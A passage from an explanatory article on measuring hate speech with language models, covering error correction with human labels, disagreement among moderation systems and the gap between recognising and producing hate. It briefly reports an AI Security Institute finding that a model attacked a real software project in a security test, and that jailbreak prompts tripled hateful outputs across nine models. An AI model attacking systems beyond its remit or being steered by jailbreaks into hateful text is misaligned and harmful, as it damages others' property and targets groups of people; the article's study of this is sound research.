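corrected share = model's share in all texts − (model's share in sample − people's share in sample).

For all outputs in Becker and colleagues' study, this gives 30.6 − 4.4, or about 26.1 per cent after rounding. That is roughly 4,300 hateful outputs instead of the 5,054 the study reports.

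GPT-5-mini's labels are still useful because combining them with the 900 human labels reduces the margin of error from about 2.9 points, with the human labels alone, to about 1.9. Without the model, people would have to label around 2,000 outputs to get the same precision.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (November 2026) shows that correction doesn't always help. One task was to estimate how the share of hate speech on Twitter and YouTube differed from that on Reddit, using 2,974 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. It compared several methods, with human labels on 300 comments available for correction. The table gives the typical error in percentage points across three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B.

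| Method | With the model's hard labels | With the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.3 to 5.5 | 3.8 to 5.2 |
| Subtracting the error found in the sample | 5.7 to 6.3 | 4.8 to 5.8 |
| Learning from the sample how far to trust the model | 4.8 to 4.9 | 4.7 to 4.8 |

The 300 human labels alone had a typical error of 5.2 points, so subtracting the model's error usually gave a less accurate estimate than leaving the model out. Subtraction removes the bias but adds noise, because the sample gives only a rough estimate of the model's error. It worked for the HateBench outputs because GPT-5-mini was wrong about hatefulness on only 9 per cent of them. The learned correction is safer because it gives a poor model less weight. With all three models, it was more accurate than the human labels alone.

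Leaving the models' labels uncorrected often gave the smallest error in this task. A researcher couldn't have known that in advance, and collecting more human labels doesn't reduce the error of an estimate that ignores them. Asking the models for probabilities is an easier improvement. Probabilities did better than hard labels with both types of correction, for all three models and all three of the paper's datasets.

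### Different models, different amounts of hate

Hakimi and colleagues labelled the same 25,974 TikTok comments in four ways, and the estimate changed considerably with the choice of model and prompt, as it did in Reiter and colleagues' experiments.

| Model and prompt | Labelled anti-immigrant |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, two questions, with reasoning | 30.6% |
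| Qwen 3.5, two questions, without reasoning | 32.0% |

The lowest figure looks right, because people labelled 21.7 per cent of the test comments anti-immigrant. But comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged with the one-question prompt made up about 40 per cent of that sample, compared with 30.2 per cent of the whole collection. People confirmed 49 per cent of them, so they must have flagged about 3.5 per cent of the others to reach 21.7 per cent overall. Applying those rates to the whole collection gives

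0.302 × 0.49 + 0.698 × 0.035 = 0.17.

People would therefore probably have called about 17 per cent of all the comments anti-immigrant, well below the lowest of the four figures. The calculation is rough, but it shows why researchers must account for the sampling before comparing a model's total with people's.

All four versions also flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much. But if border control dominated the news for a week, a chart based on any of these models could show a rise in hostility that people reading the same comments wouldn't see. Splitting the task into two questions solved the problem for some other topics. For comments about welfare and economic competition, it cut the gap between GPT-5.2 and people from 29 points to less than 1.

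Moderation systems also disagree with one another. In 2025, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems using sentences built from the same parts, such as "all" or "some", a group's name and a hateful phrase, so that they could change one part at a time. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems often classified the same sentence differently. They were more consistent for groups defined by race, gender and sexual orientation than for those defined by education, class and personal interests. Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to label a sentence hate speech.

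The study had no human labels, so it can't show which system was closest to people. But disagreement between systems limits how accurate they can both be. If two systems give different yes-or-no answers on 20 per cent of posts, one of them is wrong on each of those posts, so they can't both match people more than 90 per cent of the time. Agreement between them is less informative, because both could make the same mistakes. A good score for one system is therefore no evidence about another, even if both are language models.

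### Judging an act and refraining from it

A labelling test can't show that a model shares people's objection to hate, even if it recognises hate as they do. Older classifiers such as BERT learn to match human labels from examples, and few people would conclude that BERT objects to racism. A language model may likewise have learned what annotators tend to say. Even if its labels did express values, agreement with human labels wouldn't show that it had the same reasons as people. Llama 3, for example, correctly labelled most of the hateful sentences in Dragomir's tests but also labelled many purely personal insults as hateful.

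A model may also commit an act that it labels harmful. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a real software project during a security test, but often called such an attack harmful when asked about it separately.

Hate speech is a less dramatic example. A Mistral model in Melis and colleagues' study was fairly good at recognising hateful sentences. In Becker and colleagues' study, a small Mistral model, possibly a different version, wrote more hate than any of the other eight models. GPT-5-mini labelled 1,253 of the Mistral model's 1,836 outputs hateful, although only half of the prompts asked for something negative.

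What the models wrote also depended heavily on the prompt. Across all nine models, GPT-5-mini labelled about 13 per cent of outputs hateful when the prompt was plain and 39 per cent when it included a "jailbreak", text designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-5-nano wrote nothing that GPT-5-mini labelled hateful in either case. A labelling test would not have revealed any of this, because it only asks models to label existing text.

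Researchers could measure the gap directly by having each model label its own outputs later. If the Mistral model labelled most of those 1,253 texts hateful, its ability to recognise hate would not have stopped it from writing them. If it labelled them harmless, poor judgement could partly explain why it wrote them.
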